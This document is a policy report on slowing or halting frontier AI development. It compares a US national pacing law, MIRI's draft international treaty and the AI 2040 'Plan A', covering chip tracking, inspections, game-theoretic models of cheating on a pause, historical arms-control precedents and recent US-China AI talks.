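Even if Congress overrode a veto, Trump would still run the departments responsible for enforcing the law until January 2029. In 2024, large majorities in Congress passed the law forcing the sale of TikTok, but during 2025 Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it. He could treat a pacing law the same way, or leave the new regulator without staff. Supporters could wait for a more sympathetic president, but superintelligence might arrive between 2028 and 2032, so a law passed in 2029 could come too late.

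If the law survived its first years, the obstacles to passing it would then protect it, because its opponents would normally need 60 senators and the president's signature to repeal it. Opponents could more easily cut the regulator's budget or lobby for exemptions, and companies would have respectable arguments for many exemptions, such as those for medical research, military work or defence against hackers.

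Small exemptions can greatly shorten the delay. In Gan's scenario, the 70/25 rule causes a delay of about ten months if it takes effect when takeoff begins. Letting companies use a further 5% for capability research would reduce the delay to about seven and a half months, and a further 15% would reduce it to about four. The law would look almost unchanged, and most companies would still comply with it.

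Support would also tend to weaken as China caught up. In Gan's slowest case, the limit has to last nearly four years, a period that usually includes two congressional elections and a presidential one. Another dramatic release like Kimi K3 would be enough for candidates to campaign against the limit, even if they couldn't show that China was about to overtake the US.

Anthropic's record suggests how competitive pressure works. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Congress would face a similar choice each time China got closer. It could loosen the limit openly or do nothing while the president stopped enforcing it.

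## How much more could an enforced international agreement achieve?

An agreement that also bound China would remove much of that pressure, provided each country could check that the other was complying. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect a third country to catch up in a couple of years. With worldwide enforcement, they think a halt could last for decades.

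Their estimate of six months is half that of AI Futures, probably because it leaves out how much China would slow down without new American work to copy. None of these figures is a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive.

### A worldwide halt

Scher, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted the full text of a treaty. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run it by consensus. A technical body under the Council would track chips, approve training runs and decide which research to ban.

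Each country would have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into those centres and use them remotely.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be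 too slow for a banned run. People could keep using older models trained above the limit, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

Better algorithms would weaken this cap too. If they improved threefold each year, then after five years a training run at the limit would achieve what now takes 2.4 × 10^26 operations, more than twice California's threshold for a frontier model. A single big discovery could also weaken it suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about as much improvement as two years of ordinary progress. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips. It would allow work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

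The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and agree that their methods work. Governments might also want solutions to mass unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the limits.

In 2025 Scher and colleagues considered this design technically sufficient if countries adopted it soon, partly because the models of the time did not obviously seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. That assumption looks weaker now that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If models can do AI research, inspectors have to monitor how people use them as well as which ones they train. Scher and colleagues accept that this monitoring would be more invasive and might become impossible if capabilities kept advancing.

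### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes what its authors think governments should do. In their scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the first steps are for each country to publicly declare its compute and for the whole world to stop training new models while the two governments negotiate a longer arrangement.

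Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which the two countries, once confident that they control almost all chips, move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each side can send auditors to the other's sites. Several companies in several countries then develop AI slowly under supervision. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that this should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. In 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, development stops again for five years.

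That pause comes late, as AI Futures prefers. But AI at the level of top human experts is very close to superintelligence as this report defines it. Under a slightly looser definition, the plan would delay superintelligence by about five years instead of ten.

Plan A would slow algorithmic progress, but unlike MIRI's treaty it would require researchers to publish their ideas. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that someone might publish an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. One of the scenario's authors replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. He was open to stricter rules if governments would accept them and someone could reduce the disadvantages.

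Another participant pointed out that even if the two governments kept such an algorithm from everyone else, each could still run it in secret. The agreement would then survive only if both were too afraid of superintelligence to try.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two reasons to doubt that a permanent pause would work. It would probably collapse within years or decades, perhaps leaving a more dangerous race than before, and it would give secret projects more time to succeed. A commenter on the Plan A announcement preferred to restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve more slowly. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, but did not give a calculation for that range.

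Plan A's ten years also depend on when the deal is made. In the earliest forecasts from AI Futures staff, superintelligence arrives by 2029, so a deal that year could come too late.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines, and two or three companies dominate memory production. Inspectors could follow chips from these factories to declared data centres. China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too.

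To find existing chips, governments could compare sales records, electricity use and satellite images, and question people who build data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Astral Codex Ten reports that under Plan A the United States could be confident of covering at least 98.5% of China's chips. This figure is a target for a system nobody has built, and a small uncovered percentage of a very large stock could still be enough for a serious project.

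Inspectors then need to know what the chips are doing. With present methods, chips have to exchange much more data to train a model than to run one. If inspectors replace the fast connections between chips with slow ones, a data centre can still serve customers but cannot easily train a large model. Hardware limited in this way is called "inference-only". It would make a pause in training much easier to check, but would not prevent research with existing models.

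For more detailed checks, a data centre could declare what it had run, and inspectors could rerun some of it to see whether the results matched. They could also measure power, heat and network traffic. MIRI's treaty would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, so if the verification technology failed, the chips would be shut down instead of running unmonitored.

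Inspectors can already do some of this by counting chips, watching cameras and staying at a site day and night. America's nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Reliable remote monitoring is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that tamper-resistant controls inside chips would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress in the year or so after that estimate. They think countries could add controls to existing chips in one or two years if they were already tracking those chips.

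Astral Codex Ten also estimates one to two years for the equipment that Plan A needs. According to Rodriguez and Cox's notes on an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, engineers still have to build verification devices, kits that limit existing chips to inference, and auditing tools that protect private data. Until these exist, a complete halt is easier to verify than slow, supervised progress, because inspectors can more easily confirm that a machine is off than that it is doing only permitted research.

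Research may leave few physical traces. MIRI's treaty would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical, so tracking most of those hundreds seems possible. But a few researchers developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

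A country that suspected another could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory under the draft. Each country would still have its own intelligence agencies, though satellite images and intercepted messages may not show what a hidden data centre is training.

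### Violators and countries that never sign

Under MIRI's treaty, a country accused of cheating would have five days to explain. The Council could then increase monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. If these failed, or in an emergency, any member could take "protective actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack.

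The United States and China could each veto the Council's measures against itself, so the final protection against either country cheating would be the threat of action by the other. That threat would be faster to carry out and less violent if both countries' chips had mutual kill switches or depended on licences that both countries regularly renewed. Scher and colleagues mention these options but leave them out of the draft.

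The treaty would bar members from selling AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that refused to join. Those countries could still rent computing power in monitored data centres, unless members decided to forbid that too. The treaty would also allow protective actions against a non-member if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, would need a special arrangement because of its disputed status. It already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although it does not belong to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

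A country could withdraw from the agreement with 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making machines. This would stop a country from building up its chip industry as a member and then leaving to race ahead, but a country determined to leave might refuse to give anything up. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

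Plan A relies on each side detecting early that the other has broken the deal. The compliant side can then resume development too, so the main punishment for cheating is a return to the race both wanted to avoid. How well this deters cheating depends on how much time is left to respond.

### Why a pause gets harder to maintain

A mutual pause helps mainly because it can last longer. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause with safety research leaves a 27% worldwide risk of catastrophe if both countries take part, and 29% if only the United States does. The United States would have to restart after 12 months if it paused alone. Two countries pausing together can continue for 24 months, or even 36, which lowers the risk to 7% or 2.3% respectively. But a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% risk if the first country to finish takeoff does not end the danger from the other.

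During the pause, both countries keep adding chips while their models stay the same. The gap between the models doesn't change, but either country could close or extend it faster by secretly resuming development. In Gan's example, China would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year of compliance, and 5.74 months after two years. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the United States has to detect cheating and restart its own programme.

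Gan models the agreement as a choice for each country. In arbitrary units, cooperation is worth 2.5 to a country, an open race is worth 1, and a secret advance that the other side does not answer in time is worth 3.2. If the other country detects the cheating in time, both return to the race. For cheating not to pay, the average number of detections per month must be at least:

ln((3.2 − 1) ÷ (2.5 − 1)) ÷ response time = 0.383 ÷ response time

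With 12 months to respond, the required detection rate is about 0.032 per month. More frequent detection costs more, and no country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperating. The gain is 2.5 − 1, or 1.5, and monitoring costs 27 times the monthly detection rate, so neither country will fund a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. The agreement can therefore hold only while the response time is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months. China's catch-up time falls below this after month 18.9.

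If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can afford twice as much of it, and cooperation holds through month 31.8. The agreement does not break down at that point, because the 36-month pause planned in the example would then end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. If the United States needed two months to restart its programme, cooperation would hold only through month 10.9.

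Even while the agreement holds, it provides weak protection. Monitoring that is just strong enough to make cheating unprofitable has a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. To reduce a cheater's chance of success to 10% on the first day, the countries would need 0.19 detections per month, more than three times the rate they would pay for. Governments that thought superintelligence could destroy them would want much more than a financial deterrent, though they should also be willing to pay more.

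### A five-year pause

Plan A's final pause is much longer than 18.9 months. Gan's equations imply that after five years China could catch up in about five weeks. A government that took a month to restart would then have about a week to spare. Even with an instant response, the agreement would hold that long only if monitoring cost about a sixth of what it costs in his example.

Gan's example has a clear leader, but Plan A gives Chinese companies time to catch up before the pause. If the two sides are equal, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. If a lead must be worth 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, cooperation holds through month 12.4. If six months is enough, the agreement cannot start at Gan's original monitoring cost. A rival that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take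 about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring China in the main example.

The agreement would last longer if the countries also agreed to do equal amounts of safety research, because cooperation would be safer and more valuable. In Gan's example, it would then hold through month 25.5. Limiting the number of chips would help more, because the response time would stop shrinking if the stock of compute were fixed. MIRI's treaty lets the Council limit chips by capping annual production. Plan A instead relies on compute for most of its progress, so it would need either a freeze on chips during the final pause or much better monitoring.

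Gan assumes that the cheating country can use its whole research programme in secret. Accurate chip counts could prevent that and so also lengthen the time the country needs to catch up. Suppose inspectors control 98.5% of China's chips and a secret project uses the rest. If capability research normally takes half of a country's chips, the project has 3% of the usual research compute and, by the square-root rule, does its own research at 17% of the usual speed. The earlier catch-up formula then gives about 24 months instead of 12, though that period would shrink if the hidden stock grew.

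The exact months depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. When he uses the high risks from his own simulation, a race is so dangerous that the United States would at first rather keep waiting than restart. China would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research the threat becomes believable, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. The general result is more secure than these dates, because in every variant he tested that gave the countries any time to respond, they had less time after two years of growing compute. A five-year pause is possible in his model, but only if the countries plan for this from the start.

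### How an agreement should end

Governments may refuse to enter an agreement if they cannot see how to leave it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined eight treaties or treaty systems on weapons and the environment and found none that specified what achievement would end it. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country can leave. The United States used a withdrawal clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

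Finke recommends five-year limits while a new organisation works out the conditions that must be met before development can safely resume. These would have to cover AI acting outside human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the countries could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. Governments took a similar approach to the ozone layer, agreeing to research the problem before choosing detailed measures, but the AI limits would start at once because AI changes much faster.

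A fixed end date makes the agreement easier to accept, but companies could spend the last year collecting chips and preparing to race. They would also know when to lobby against renewal. Conditions based on safety avoid these problems but are harder to verify. For example, if development could resume after a period without serious AI accidents, such a period might only show that the permitted models were safe. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could also cause an accident deliberately.

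Finke would let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, while MIRI would require twelve. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member could respond before a country outside the agreement overtook it. If no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI, Finke would not include a right to withdraw. MIRI's longer notice and requirement to surrender chips give the remaining members more protection but make joining riskier. Finke thinks countries that feel trapped are more likely to break the rules.

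### Objections and replies

People who expect large benefits from AI object that an agreement would delay those benefits, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues accept this delay, though they would keep today's models and most specialised AI. Plan A would give up much less. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Such rapid change would bring other problems that a longer halt would postpone.

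Inspection could expose military and commercial secrets. MIRI's treaty would let sensitive sites use more automated monitoring and fewer foreign inspectors, who could not remove data. This is only a partial solution, because a government planning to cheat would probably do so at a sensitive site. Political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to check compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's monitoring costs do not include that danger, so they may understate what governments would have to give up.

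The powers to track researchers and control most chips could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence, with far fewer checks on their power. They also suggest keeping the legal powers narrow and sharing control among several countries. But their Council would start with two members, and other countries could only recommend changes. Countries without a vote might reasonably see the treaty as protecting American and Chinese power as well as their own safety.

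The treaty could also lead to war. Scher and colleagues want to state the threat of force openly because they think a clear threat is more likely to prevent cheating. They cite the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and bombing a data centre in a country that has them would be far more dangerous. A country outside the treaty would also not have promised to treat the attack as defensive. The case for accepting this risk depends on believing that superintelligence is about as dangerous as nuclear war, and on having good evidence that the target is building it.

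Political will is the least certain requirement. Scher and colleagues say neither the United States nor China was concerned enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They propose starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information, then testing verification before agreeing on limits. They think leaders who understood the danger would accept the full treaty. Reaching an agreement could take a long time. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991.

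Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that even shared fear would bring the United States and China to an agreement. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington may find unacceptable. Beijing might see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Verifying that each country kept to the terms would not settle who should benefit from them.

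Gan's results support part of this objection. His main example gives each country half the control over AI in a race. If the United States could expect 60%, China would gain less by cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, and the agreement would hold for less than three months. If China could expect 55%, it would hold through month 25.7. So the terms that make an agreement more stable may be the ones the US government likes least.

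### National law and an agreement compared

The table shows the time gained if countries follow the rules. Its setup times do not include the years it might take to pass a law or negotiate a treaty.

| | American law alone | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time gained | About a year if research stops; more if it continues slowly and China depends heavily on American work | Potentially decades | Ten years in the scenario, from 2030 to 2040 |
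| Time to set up | A simple halt could start almost at once; detailed rules need trained auditors | 120 days to declare chips; two to five years for reliable controls inside them | One to two years for monitoring equipment |
| Parties needed | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | The United States and China first, then nearly every country | The United States and China, then the rest of the world |
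| Enforcement | Auditors, courts, fines and prison | Inspectors, sanctions, denial of chips and, as a last resort, force | Mutual inspection and the threat of a renewed race |
| Main way it fails | China catches up, or Washington lifts the limits first | A secret project or a country outside the agreement finds a way to build superintelligence with few chips | Growing compute leaves too little time to respond to cheating |

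## Could a national law lead to an international agreement?

The United States could pass a national law and then seek an international agreement. AI Futures would like American limits to become international ones as early as possible, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make seeking agreements official policy. But China might not be more willing to sign once American companies had slowed down.

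### Arguments for and against going first

A government that slows its own companies makes a real sacrifice, which gives other governments some reason to believe it is worried. If China followed, as AI Futures thinks it might, the United States and China could have similar rules before anyone had negotiated a treaty.

Passing a US law first would also test the rules. AI Futures recommends broadly similar limits for domestic and international use, so auditors who had spent a year inside American companies would know which limits are easy to cheat. Their experience would only partly apply to an international agreement, because a government might tamper with the hardware in its own data centres, while a company is unlikely to. China would also make slower progress if it raced alone, because it would have less American work to copy, and this might make an agreement more attractive.

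The main argument against the United States going first is that China would benefit from American restraint without promising anything. It would face less danger from American AI and have time to catch up. American negotiators could offer to continue the halt, but that would give China a reason to make concessions only if it believed the halt might otherwise end.

A halt also uses up some of the lead that a later halt would need. In the earlier example, where China starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up, a six-month halt shrinks the lead to 1.9 months. If American companies then returned to full speed, the lead would grow back to 5.2 months within a year by the same formula, because China would still rely on copying them. The next halt could then last 11 months instead of 12. A trial halt would therefore shorten a later one only slightly, provided it came well enough before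 takeoff to leave time to rebuild the lead.

Finally, a failed law might discredit the idea of pacing. If companies evaded the law, or a Chinese company released the world's best model while it was in force, opponents of pacing would cite the failure for years.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence, whatever other countries did. His officials had concluded that the weapons were of little military use, because their effects were hard to predict and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Protests over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam gave Nixon a political reason to act as well.

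Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons, but the Soviet Union insisted on banning chemical weapons at the same time. The Soviet Union dropped that demand in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Nixon's decision to end the US biological weapons programme probably helped, since the United States no longer had one to protect.

The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet officials secretly expanded their programme after signing, and it eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior scientist defected and exposed the programme in 1989, and President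 Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

Nixon's gesture of good faith helped produce a treaty that was supposed to stop the programme. But Ken Alibek, one of its former deputy heads, later said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about giving up their own weapons.

### Nuclear tests

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. President Eisenhower went ahead with the American series but offered in August to stop for a year from 31 October while the two countries and Britain negotiated. The public was afraid of radioactive fallout, and some of his advisers thought a test ban would preserve the American lead in weapon design. After two Soviet tests in early November, none of the three countries tested for almost three years, although they had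 no treaty or inspectors.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, a day or two after announcing that it would. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, so it must have been preparing in secret for some time. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. In Gan's model of cheating, the US response time for atmospheric tests was nearly eight months.

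After the testing moratorium collapsed, President Kennedy refused to rely on another one without inspections. But the collapse did not discredit a test ban for long. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were more eager to reduce the danger of war. On 10 June 1963, Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. In July, negotiators in Moscow took less than two weeks to agree on the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

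The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections; the United States had asked for seven a year, and the Soviet Union had offered three. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if it limited the release of models, which anyone can see, but did not cover in-house research.

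### CFC spray cans

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. In March 1978, American regulators issued a ban on CFCs in nearly all spray cans, which took effect in stages from October. Spray cans had accounted for about half of American CFC use, but the ban cost little because manufacturers could switch to other gases or to pumps. Many had already switched because customers were avoiding CFCs.

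Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans on CFC spray cans. The European Community agreed in 1980 only to cut CFC use in spray cans by 30% and to stop adding production capacity. World production fell at first, then rose again as industry used more CFCs for foam, refrigeration and cleaning electronics. When the United States and its partners proposed a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans in the mid-1980s, the Europeans could object that the Americans would not have to make any further cuts.

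Two events helped end the deadlock. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, the American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits. It expected further American regulation and did not want foreign competitors to escape it. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required countries to halve CFC use by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Governments later strengthened it to require a complete phase-out.

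The CFC case is the best of the three precedents for passing a national law before a treaty, mainly because the threat of more domestic law gave American companies a reason to want a treaty. A law that slowed OpenAI and Anthropic would likewise give them a reason to lobby for limits on DeepSeek and Moonshot. But DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and AI companies have no obvious substitute for more capable models.

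### How AI differs

In 1969 and 1978, the United States gave up things it could easily do without, so it could have kept both bans forever, whatever other countries did. A halt to frontier AI would mean giving up far more, which might make it a more convincing signal but would also make it harder to keep.

AI research is also harder to check than nuclear testing. Instruments can detect an atmospheric explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. Biological weapons posed the same problem, since laboratories that make vaccines can also grow anthrax, but with AI, inspectors could at least count the chips.

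Time is the biggest difference. More than two years passed between Nixon's announcement and the convention, almost five between Eisenhower's offer and the test ban treaty, and nine between the spray can ban and the Montreal Protocol. If an American halt can last only about a year, a treaty that took as long as any of these would come too late. A slowdown that let some research continue would leave more time for negotiation, and so would starting early.

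### A law with conditions

Congress could keep some bargaining strength by making the limit depend on what China does. AI Futures suggests that the United States could respond in kind if China adopted similar rules, and relax its own limit on risk if China sped up.

Congress set a precedent in 1992 when it stopped US nuclear tests for nine months, allowed a few more until September 1996, and banned them after that unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush disliked the provision but signed it because Congress had attached it to a spending bill. Most nuclear powers then signed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, though it has never taken effect. When India and Pakistan tested in 1998, the American ban lapsed and the United States was free to resume testing, but President Clinton chose not to.

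The Supreme Court has also accepted laws that depend on foreign conduct. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), it upheld a law requiring the president to impose tariffs when he found that other countries were treating American goods unfairly.

For example, suppose Congress halts frontier development when China is six months behind, and wants American companies to restart while they are still two months ahead. With the numbers from the earlier example, China's gap after *t* months is:

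gap = 7.54 × e^(−0.133*t*) − 1.54

After 5.7 months, the gap falls to two months. But Chinese companies might keep new models in-house for two months before American officials learn what the models can do, and American companies might need another month to restart research. If the law lapsed only when officials saw a two-month gap, research would restart in month 8.7, when the gap would be less than a month. To allow for this three-month delay, the law should lapse when officials see a 3.7-month gap.

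| When the law lapses | Length of halt (months) | Lead at restart (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At a gap of 2 months | 8.7 | 0.8 |
| At a gap of 3.7 months | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| At 3.7 months, but China is really two months closer than tests show | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| At 3.7 months, but China is really two months further behind than tests show | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Estimates of China's lag vary enough that an error of two months is realistic. Courts and companies would also need a definite threshold. American models would not improve during a halt, so Congress could set the threshold as a fixed test score. At Epoch AI's rate of 8 index points per four months, the law would lapse when a Chinese model came within about 7.5 points of the best American one.

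To apply this rule, the government must know how capable the best Chinese models are, including those not yet released. Officials can download and test open models, but they would need intelligence about the others. They should not leave the testing to American companies, which would want China to look strong to end the halt. CAISI could do the testing, but it would need protection from political pressure. According to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from the Asia Society Center for China Analysis, administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its evaluations, though it published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 the following month.

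The law could also extend or tighten the halt if China adopted a similar limit. That would require much better information, because if Chinese test scores stopped rising, companies might be obeying the limit or hiding their best models. American officials would have to see how Chinese companies used their chips, which they could not do reliably unless China let inspectors in. Congress could start with smaller exchanges, such as extending the halt by three months if China declared its large data centres and American intelligence found the list plausible.

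A conditional law gives China a reason to stay below the threshold, because crossing it would restart the American programme. If China crossed anyway, it would have the same reason to hide the fact. The Soviet Union's secret preparations to resume nuclear testing in 1961 suggest that governments should plan for such concealment.

### Where the United States and China stand

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis attributes this mainly to a lack of officials with technical expertise and authority over frontier models.

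The two countries resumed talks on AI in 2026. Officials discussed it during trade consultations in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and China calls it AI. The governments promise to discuss risks and benefits but don't mention slowing AI development.

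In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more modest American plans on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

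Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that when an interviewer asked what the minimum safeguards would be, Trump said he and Xi had not gone into definitions.

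Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention joint guardrails or a military agreement.

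Neither government offers in these statements to limit training, research compute or automated AI research. Both have also turned down weaker commitments. China did not endorse a 2024 document on responsible military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported. The United States refused to sign the February 2025 Paris AI summit declaration, which China signed.

The sharpest dispute is over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China also threatened countermeasures. Chip controls would let an American halt last longer, but they are what China most wants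 removed. The United States could offer access to chips in return for inspections, but if the agreement then failed, China would catch up sooner.

### China's own rules

China regulates AI services more strictly than the United States does, but it mostly regulates what the public can use. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of many public services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt systems that developers do not offer to the public in China, so a company can do in-house research without either step. China has also required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

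Chinese officials do discuss the larger dangers. The country's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. Xi's calls for human control are therefore weak evidence that China would slow down. If it did decide to, the government could probably act faster than Congress. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin.

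Deciding what to limit would be harder. The Asia Society's Center for China Analysis argues that neither the US nor China has an institution that can both test frontier models and act on the results. In the US, CAISI has the expertise but no power over releases. China has several powerful ministries but no body clearly authorised to evaluate frontier risks. The centre expects the two countries to spend at least one or two years building narrow arrangements, starting with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological misuse. It considers cooperation on recursive self-improvement possible only in the most optimistic case.

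A US law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents could help lead to an international agreement, even if it didn't slow AI development. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would each first need to make their own companies report such incidents. The two governments could then agree on which incidents to tell each other about. No federal law yet requires these reports, and California law usually allows 15 days, which is much too long for an emergency channel.
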